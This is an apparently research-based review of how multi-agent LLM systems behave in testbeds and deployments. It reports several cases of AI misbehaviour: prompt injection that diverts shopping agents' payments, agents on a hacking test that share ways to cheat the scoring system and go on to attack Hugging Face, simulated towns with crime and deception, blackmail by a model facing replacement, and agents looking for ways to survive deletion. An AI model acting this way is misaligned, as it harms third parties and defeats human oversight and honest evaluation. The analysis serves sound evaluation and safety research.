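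Gossip stopped working at a population size proportional to the number of people each report reached multiplied by how long the report lasted. Doubling the reach and halving the duration left that size unchanged. An earlier version of the test did not follow this rule. This may be because agents in that version could remember only 20 reports, so new ones pushed out old ones, but the researchers also changed how they measured failure between the two versions.

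Wu and Xiao then had LLMs make the decisions. With eight agents, one of them programmed to keep its money, gossip led to ten punishments. With 64 agents, gossip did not reach any of 945 decisions. Part of this difference may be because each group had only one cheat, which made up an eighth of the small group but less than 2% of the large one.

This kind of failure can also happen among people, because a message that reaches four people covers little of any large population. A persona cannot prevent it, since no agent can react to a report it never receives. However, LLM agents can also respond differently to the same fact depending on how the software words it. When a prompt said how many participants had reported a partner, population size had no detectable effect on the agents' responses. When it also gave the percentage, agents took population size into account. Five reports are 12.5%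 of a group of 40 but 0.5% of a group of 1,000, so the same gossip may become less effective as a platform grows if the platform displays percentages.

Larger groups sometimes find it harder to agree, but not always. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiment, where agents saw everyone's choices, groups beyond a certain size could not agree. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, where agents met in pairs, larger groups nearly always agreed, and the winning word became more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so the model's slight bias increasingly determines the word.

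To study groups this large, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each LLM was to choose each word given each possible memory, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The method closely matched direct runs of the LLMs, but it would not work for agents that hold open-ended conversations, because they have too many possible histories to list.

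Such records can also go out of date. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the share of agents that gave money without any information about their partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the LLM provider had not changed the model's name. Bad reports about the partner still reduced giving. It may therefore be safer to predict the direction of an effect than its size, even when the model appears to be the same.

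## How agents interact when they have tasks and tools

Except for the agents in Anthropic's office market, the populations described so far mostly posted, voted or picked words, and had no task they could fail. In a multi-agent deployment, a principal gives each agent a goal, and messages matter only if they help reach that goal.

### One message in a coding team

Suppose an online shop tells four agents to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. They must finish by this evening and must not disrupt refunds. A lead agent divides the work between an investigator, a programmer and a tester. The investigator tells the lead agent that the shop's software repeats a payment request whenever the bank responds slowly, and recommends that the programmer stop the repeats for purchases but keep them for refunds. The lead agent passes this on, and the programmer edits a file the whole team shares.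 The tester runs its checks, and the new version goes online.

Suppose the lead agent shortens the report to "stop the repeated payment requests". The programmer does so and the tests for double charges pass, but refunds start to fail that evening. The programmer couldn't have noticed the omission because it never saw the original report. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use the term "coordination tax" for the drawback of compressing what a team knows into messages.

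A platform shows a social media post to whoever the feed selects, and those readers are free to ignore it, whereas the investigator's report went privately to one reader who had to act on it. The resulting change stays in the shared file, where later agents will build on it even if they never see the report. The shop can measure success by counting wrong charges. Delay does harm, because each call to the LLM costs money and the fault continues in the meantime. Counting replies and likes, as researchers do on Moltbook, would be a poor way to judge whether this team did its job.

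### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team structures:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their answers without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent (the orchestrator) hands out the work and reviews the results.
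- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk to one another.

The table shows how two of these structures changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
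| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The average change across all tasks and team structures was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and losses. Financial analysis was easy to divide, since one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent built a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

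Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. This makes the comparison fair, but a company willing to pay for more steps might get better results from a team. The software and command-line results are imprecise because each combination of model and team structure attempted only 20 of those tasks.

The researchers suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This figure comes from a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to:

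0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when P is about 0.17, a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the other coefficient is exactly right. There are also exceptions on both sides of the 45% threshold. Decentralised teams improved office work by 5.6% although single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse at command-line work although single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

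Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. Independent teams failed about 63% of tasks, only 1.2 times the single-agent rate of about 53%. The amplification measure had no significant relationship with performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

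Larger teams can also become inefficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents developed applications together, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up more of the work, and token use rose per agent and in total. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because low token use per agent can still add up to high token use per finished application.

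### Where teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, using more than 200 tasks. With the help of six expert annotators, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Some failures come from the system's design, as when agents repeat steps or lose the conversation history. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input or doesn't ask for clarification. The rest come from inadequate checking of the result. The shop's refund problem would belong to more than one category, since the lead agent left out a fact and the tester didn't check refunds.

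*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Researchers might have anticipated the first failure from simulated social networks, where bots also tend to follow a majority. Those networks would be less likely to reveal the second, which depends on agents relying on work they have handed to one another. These are single cases, so they don't show how common either failure is.

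Cemri and colleagues' systems each had a shared workspace and a common orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with separate principals and private information, such as a buyer's and a supplier's agents. Three of the earlier failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't occur here because they require a shared process. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious, and new failures appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

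### Buying and selling through agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents acted for separate principals. Buyer agents represented customers, and seller agents represented either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, send and receive messages, make offers and pay. A small market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

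Each customer wanted one to three items at a low price, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average, the value is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating earns a utility of $12, while one that pays $8 at a restaurant without it loses $8. The researchers can therefore measure how much worse the cheaper meal is.

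The researchers first varied search quality. When buyer agents received the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and read through pages of ten results. Even then, the leading companies' models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

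The agents made worse purchases when they had more options. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its purchases.

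The order of offers had the largest effect. Models chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, and some never waited for another. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of search results affected the leading models much less, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third of three identical businesses 57–67% of the time.

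When offers are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first one. The bias toward first offers becomes harmful when offers differ, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why long lists of results led to worse purchases. In a real market, it would reward businesses for fast replies more than for good food or low prices.

The researchers also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, including invented awards and reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and text posing as instructions to the buyer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also misled the small models.

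A model that resists one problem can still be vulnerable to another. Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A weak model can also look safe because it does so little. Qwen3-14B rarely paid the dishonest businesses, but mainly because it often failed to complete any payment.

The market was a simulation with invented customers and businesses. Its agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that lied about its awards did not risk its reputation as a real one might. But the buyer agents did what a deployed shopping agent would do, so the results are more relevant to such agents than those of a test in which bots only discuss restaurants.

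### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness, and OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

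The test contributed to the problem because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were, unintentionally, impossible to break into in the permitted way. One agent assigned an impossible target started the main board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The investigators used software to sort the board's content from 7 to 13 July by purpose.

| Purpose | Number |
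|---|---|
| Sharing information or ideas | 37,386 messages |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 messages |
| Reporting results | 6,716 messages |
| Coordination | 3,810 messages |
| Automated logs | 3,115 messages |
| Sharing files | 5,161 files |

The software left about 75,000 entries unclassified, many of them probably fragments of files. Nearly 25,000 messages named a particular recipient.

Most of the shared information concerned ways to cheat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI did not check the record of their work for this, but the agents believed that the scoring system would read it and reject answers obtained this way. They spread this mistake along with useful facts, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check.

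#### How the agents shared the work

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients handed parts of their work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

Agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the resource. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent.

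Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. An agent could observe parts of the scoring process only by submitting an answer, which ended its run. It could still arrange for its findings to reach the board afterwards. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to join these experiments. One reluctant recruit wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

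The agents seem to have been organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). According to Wijk and colleagues' figures, the main coordinator sent only about 10% of assignments while it was active, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring system during the period under investigation, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

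#### Why agents joined the attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how the test was scored. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part. After an early attempt succeeded and another agent confirmed it, hundreds more joined within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent motive or motives.

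| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about or gain access to the scoring system | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain access to shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to learn about the scoring system. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the full report, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to hide cheating, it was mostly from the automated scoring system.

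These motives are less certain than the message counts. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. The investigation did not cover whether this explains their willingness to help.

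The 90% figure also describes a selected group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never posted on the board. Those that did usually had impossible tasks and had already begun looking for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten agents would join an attack if another agent invited them.

### Which behaviours a simulated network could have revealed

A simulated social network could probably have shown the rush to join. Bots herded strongly in the music experiment, and a similar test could measure how many agents join a project after seeing others join. But that test would miss part of the explanation, because the agents on the message board also had evidence that the early attempt had worked, and some may have joined for that reason.

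Shared rules could also appear without tools, as the conventions in the naming game did. A group given an imaginary shared resource might invent owners and vetoes. But a researcher would need to attach consequences to the resource to test whether agents obey the rules when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

On the message board, agents requested specific information, received it and sometimes worked together for hours. Moltbook would have been a poor basis for predicting this, because most comments there go unanswered. The agents on the message board most likely helped one another more because they needed something from one another, but the comparison can't prove this because the models also differed. Still, a simulated forum without tasks might have made agents look much less cooperative than they can be.

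An agent can make a sacrifice only if it has something to lose. A bot on a simulated network can write that it will give up everything for the group, but it still gets its next turn. The recruits on the message board had a score and a limited budget, and some lost their chance of completing their task. Cheating likewise requires a rule and a reward for breaking it. Researchers could create these conditions on a simulated network, without internet access, by giving bots a place to talk and scored tasks, some of them impossible. This setup might have revealed the search for ways to fool the scoring system, but the network would then be closer to a simulated workplace than to a copy of X.

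The agents needed tools to carry out the attack. Without tools, they could have discussed breaking into a company, but a researcher could not have told whether they were able or willing to do it. The preference for first offers also depends on what agents can do, because buying the first meal ends a buyer agent's search, while a bot that likes the first post it sees can still like the next one.

It is harder to say how much depended on the models' abilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that the company describes as highly persistent, and some worked for days. A small model that loses track of a purchase would be unlikely to run a project with hundreds of participants. However, most of the remaining agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not unique to the internal model. Testing the same models with solvable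 tasks, without a message board or with smaller budgets would help separate these causes. Outside researchers could run these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and closed it to research.

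## When a testbed result carries over to deployed agents

A company that sees its agents spread a false claim in a testbed will want to know how often they would do so in deployment. It can estimate this from the testbed rate only if agents respond the same way to the same situation in both settings, the testbed includes every kind of situation that matters in deployment, and the company knows how common each kind is in deployment.

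### Adjusting a result for a different population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study cause and effect, worked out when researchers can apply the result of an experiment to a different population. In the simplest case, researchers can use the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is something the researcher does, such as planting a false claim, and y is the outcome, such as the claim spreading. z is a characteristic of a group of agents that affects the outcome, such as whether they all run on the same model. P refers to the testbed and P* to the deployment. The researcher multiplies the testbed's result for each kind of group by that kind's share of the deployment, then adds the products.

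Suppose a false claim spreads in 60% of single-model groups and 20% of mixed ones. A testbed with equal numbers of both will show it spreading in 40% of groups. If 90% of the groups in a deployment run on a single model, the formula predicts a higher rate:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

No agent has to behave differently for the rate to rise from 40% to 56%, because only the mix of groups has changed.

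Now suppose half of the deployed groups of each kind also have tools, and no group in the testbed did. The formula requires a rate for groups with tools, which nobody has measured. A fact-checking tool might stop the claim, and an email tool might spread it further. Groups without tools contribute 28 percentage points to the overall rate, and groups with tools could contribute between 0 and 50, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. More testbed runs without tools would not narrow this range.

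### What a testbed has to reproduce

The characteristics that belong in z depend on what the claim is about.

| Claim about | What the testbed must reproduce | Data to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| People | How people respond to the change under study, how much they vary, and what their feeds show them | People's responses to a similar change |
| A public of humans and AI agents | Both populations, their proportions, and how each responds to the other, including whether people know which accounts are AI | Records of people and agents interacting |
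| AI agents | The mix of models, their instructions, memory and tools, their incentives, the channels between them, and their timing | Records of the deployed agents |

Incentives and communication channels can matter in combination. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. The software put the file from each successful submission in a library that all the agents could read. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and the trick spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected to the cheating. A testbed with no shared library and no competition would have lacked both conditions that DeepMind's account connects with the spread.

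Deployed agents may also find channels that nobody planned, such as the public wiki where thousands of them helped one another pass a timed test. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A testbed that copies only the official channels, however faithfully, would leave out the wiki.

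Making bots behave more like humans can make a testbed worse for studying AI agents. If a false report passes along a chain of ten agents that each take five seconds to respond, it reaches the end in under a minute. If a simulator gives the agents human-like delays of ten minutes each, the report takes 100 minutes, and a supervisor appears to have plenty of time to stop it.

One argument on the other side comes from *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares two populations of agents from the incidents of 2026 with people in disasters. When the usual means of communication fail in an earthquake or flood, people gather on whatever channel remains and improvise rules and sources of information. The paper finds the same pattern among the agents. Research on human crowds could therefore suggest what to look for, such as agents regrouping elsewhere after a company closes their message board.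 But similar patterns can have different causes, and the agents in these incidents weren't playing people, so a persona would not be needed to produce this one.

### Crime and collapse in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real deployments by running agents for longer and giving them more to do. They built five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in each copy for 15 days. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, three kinds of memory, over 120 tools, and access to live news and weather. They needed energy to survive and could pass laws at the town hall with 70% of the vote. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

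The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software included a tool for each. The table combines the paper's survival and deception figures with the crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's web page about the experiment.

| Town | Agents left at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
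| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 12 |

The Grok town collapsed after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all were gone within a week. Most of the deceptions were agents begging for credits, which they needed to keep running, when the town's ledger showed that they had some. Akkil and colleagues emphasise that the crime-free Claude town had the most deceptions, but its agents were also around for longer. Its ten agents lasted 15 days and averaged 0.12 deceptions per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 in the Grok town.

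The experiment supports the claim that changing the model can drastically change the outcome in this town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, but report figures from only one run of each. They used the companies' cheaper models and say the results are neither a ranking nor evidence about causes.

The simulation does not show that a customer-service agent running on Grok would turn to violence. Such an agent has no tool for arson, and nobody ran the town without the criminal tools. Others have drawn bolder conclusions. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes the collapse as a form of harm to communities, "even if virtual". It also credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had 683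 crimes. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the platform's makers call it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. They also say the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, though the Grok agents did so in less than four days.

#### Predicting the mixed town

The mixed town offers a small test of transfer. A researcher who had seen only the single-model towns might use each model's crime rate there to predict what would happen when the models lived together. These are the paper's rates, as a share of all actions:

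| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

If each model's agents had committed crimes at the same rate per action as in their single-model town, the mixed town would have had about 385 crimes. The paper reports 237. Most of the difference comes from the three Grok agents, which committed 10 crimes instead of the predicted 105. The prediction assumes that a model behaves the same way whatever its neighbours do, which seems to be false here. The characteristic z would therefore have to describe the whole group, not just each agent's model.

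Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them, but there are other possible explanations. Grok agents may have had more attacks to retaliate against in their own town, and their rate there covers only the few days before the town collapsed. The paper treats the levelling-off of crime in the mixed town as a possible sign of restraint, but according to Emergence AI's page, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

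The evidence that good agents pick up bad habits is even weaker. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But by the paper's count, the two Claude agents there committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Studies of simulated users are among the few that directly measure the gap between a testbed and real use. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an LLM plays a customer who wants to return a product or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to update a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. Researchers can measure the gap by replacing the simulated customer with a person and leaving everything else unchanged.

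In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first compared customer simulators by keeping GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is between two simulators, so it doesn't show how far either is from real customers.

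For that comparison, people in four countries played the customers in 18 of the tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always did. Its success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close. But the average hides errors in opposite directions:

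- On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with people.
- On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it managed only 39.0% with people.

The average gap was 15.1 points, ignoring the direction of the errors. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the researchers rated difficulty from only five attempts. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. This kind of chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, since the agent's average across all the retail tasks was above 60%.

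The gap also depends on who the real customers are. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also had the lower success rate (39.4% compared with 50.6%). A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would have the least accurate picture of how well the agent serves the second group.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed their approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups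 of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

A simulator that doesn't write like a person can still predict how often an agent will succeed. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Yet its error in predicting the agent's success at different levels of difficulty was 9.6 points, the lowest of the 16 simulators in the main comparison and not much worse than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A developer might accept such a simulator for estimating how often the agent completes a task, but shouldn't rely on it to learn how the agent handles an angry customer.

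### Multiplying by a safety factor

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organisations on testing teams of agents before deployment. It lists five simplifications that can stop a simulation's results from applying elsewhere: testing one kind of agent in isolation, offering few tools, using game-like scenarios, stopping after a short time, and giving agents tidy, structured information.

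Removing the simplifications doesn't solve the problem. Reid and colleagues warn that a simulation can become more realistic in general while becoming harder to calibrate to one real system. Emergence World, for example, has many agents, many tools, long runs and live news, but it doesn't reproduce any particular company's deployment.

They suggest allowing for the remaining uncertainty with a safety factor:

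estimated failure rate in deployment = p × n

Here p is the failure rate in the simulation and n is the safety factor. With a 2% failure rate and a factor of 5, a company would plan for 10%. Reid and colleagues recommend a smaller factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting, but they give no method for choosing the factor.

Multiplying the simulated failure rate doesn't help when the simulation shows no failures, because the result is still zero. A company could instead multiply the highest rate consistent with its tests. If 200 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and a factor of 5 would raise this to 7.5%. This estimate still wouldn't account for a failure that requires a tool the simulation lacks.

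A theoretical argument is unlikely to supply the factor. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes as a rule of thumb that losses of validity multiply across the stages of an evaluation. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulation 80% and the scoring 75%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). This doesn't justify a factor of 2.4 (1 / 0.42), because a test that captures 42% of what it should doesn't necessarily miss 58% of failures and could even exaggerate them.

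The best justification would be a track record. A company could divide each deployed system's failure rate by the rate it had found in simulation. If the ratios for ten systems ranged from 0.5 to 4, multiplying the simulated rates by 4 would have given a high enough estimate for all ten. An eleventh system of the same kind would still have about a one in eleven chance of having the highest ratio yet. For a new kind of system, the record would be much weaker evidence. In Emergence World, just moving agents to the mixed town cut Grok's crime rate to about a tenth, raised GPT-5-mini's slightly, and raised Claude's from zero to a small rate, which multiplying zero by any factor could not have predicted.

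### When agents recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes it harder to apply testbed results to deployed agents, because a testbed is always a test and a deployment usually isn't.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort records of the two. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. LLMs also recognised many of the social experiments in the PIMMUR audit from the instructions.

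Recognising a test matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

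Suppose the model thinks it is in a test in 80% of testbed runs but only 10% of similar situations in deployment. The transport formula then gives a blackmail rate of about 16% in the testbed and about 50% in deployment. This calculation assumes that the model's belief causes the difference in blackmail rates, which the experiment doesn't establish. The model itself classified the runs as tests or real, and the ones it considered real may have differed in other ways.

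Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the software that scored them, so an agent with no score to improve would have had less reason to join in.

The evidence from simulated towns is more anecdotal. In the first Emergence World, an agent called Mira began testing whether its posts on a public billboard could influence the human operators. A second version followed in September 2026, with seven towns and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. According to *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a Chinese news report by 杨, agents voted to "kill" another agent because of a claim they hadn't checked. When they thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. These agents evidently reacted to being in an experiment, but without a comparison group that had no reason to expect a shutdown, it is hard to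 tell how much of their other behaviour this explains.

Researchers can make a testbed harder to recognise as a test by using real documents and realistic tasks. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Asking the model whether it is being tested is less useful, because the question may suggest the idea, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

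### Checks that would reveal failed transfer

Before a deployment, researchers can look for results that won't carry over by changing the testbed one step at a time. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend choosing the conditions in advance and keeping everything else fixed. Otherwise, a change in how the software stores memories or handles a badly written request could be mistaken for a change in the model.

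If a testbed was built to simulate people, the natural first step is to replace the bots' personas with the instructions that the deployed agents will have. If a false claim spreads in 60% of groups with personas and 20% without, the original result was largely due to the personas. Detecting smaller differences takes many runs. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 40% from a rate of 56%, a researcher needs about 150 groups in each condition. A group of 1,000 agents still counts as one observation, because its members influence one another.

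The next step is to repeat the test with different models. In a 12-hour simulation of software development, Anthropic increased the number of agents from 10 to 80 and measured the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the shared code. That share fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 but stayed high for Sonnet 5. With 80 agents, the two older models opened 876 and 980 proposals and completed few of them. A researcher who had tested only those two models might have concluded that large teams of agents can't combine their work.

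Tools can be added last, starting with those that could do the least harm. Agents might first be able to look things up, then to edit files in an isolated copy of the company's system, and finally to contact the outside world under supervision. Reid and colleagues point out that adding a tool, or even rewording a prompt, effectively creates a different agent, so earlier results need rechecking at each stage. They also warn that the extra human oversight in a pilot can hide problems that appear once that oversight is reduced.

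Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only when features are combined. Competition between agents and a shared library that lets them see one another's files might each be harmless alone, yet together they might spread cheating quickly. Seven features that can each be on or off have 128 combinations, too many to test thoroughly, so researchers have to choose the ones that resemble the deployment.

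The most demanding check is to predict what a deployment will do before seeing any data from it. In the example of the false claim, the researcher would publish the prediction of 56% with a margin of error, alongside the unadjusted 40% for comparison. If the claim then spread in 57% of the deployed groups, that would be some evidence for the adjustment. If it spread in 85%, z would be missing something important. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a town's first week could be enough to forecast how it ends up, since the towns had clearly diverged by then. But they noticed this after the runs had finished, and they haven't reported a forecast for a new town or for a company's agents.

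### The case for simple testbeds

Although a testbed has to reproduce a lot, the largest and most realistic one isn't necessarily the best. Zhu and colleagues liken a controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the airflow steady to compare two wings. The measurements don't guarantee how either wing will perform in untested conditions, but without the control it would be hard to tell whether the wing or the weather made the difference.

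In Emergence World, many conditions change at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a result. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the agents' long-term behaviour to any single cause while live news is coming in, though researchers can switch the news off. When the Grok agents' crime rate fell in the mixed town, their neighbours, the threats and the length of the run had all changed too. The naming game is far less realistic, but it let researchers trace a group's bias to how agents reacted to two failed matches. They could also repeat it many times, whereas each town took 15 days.

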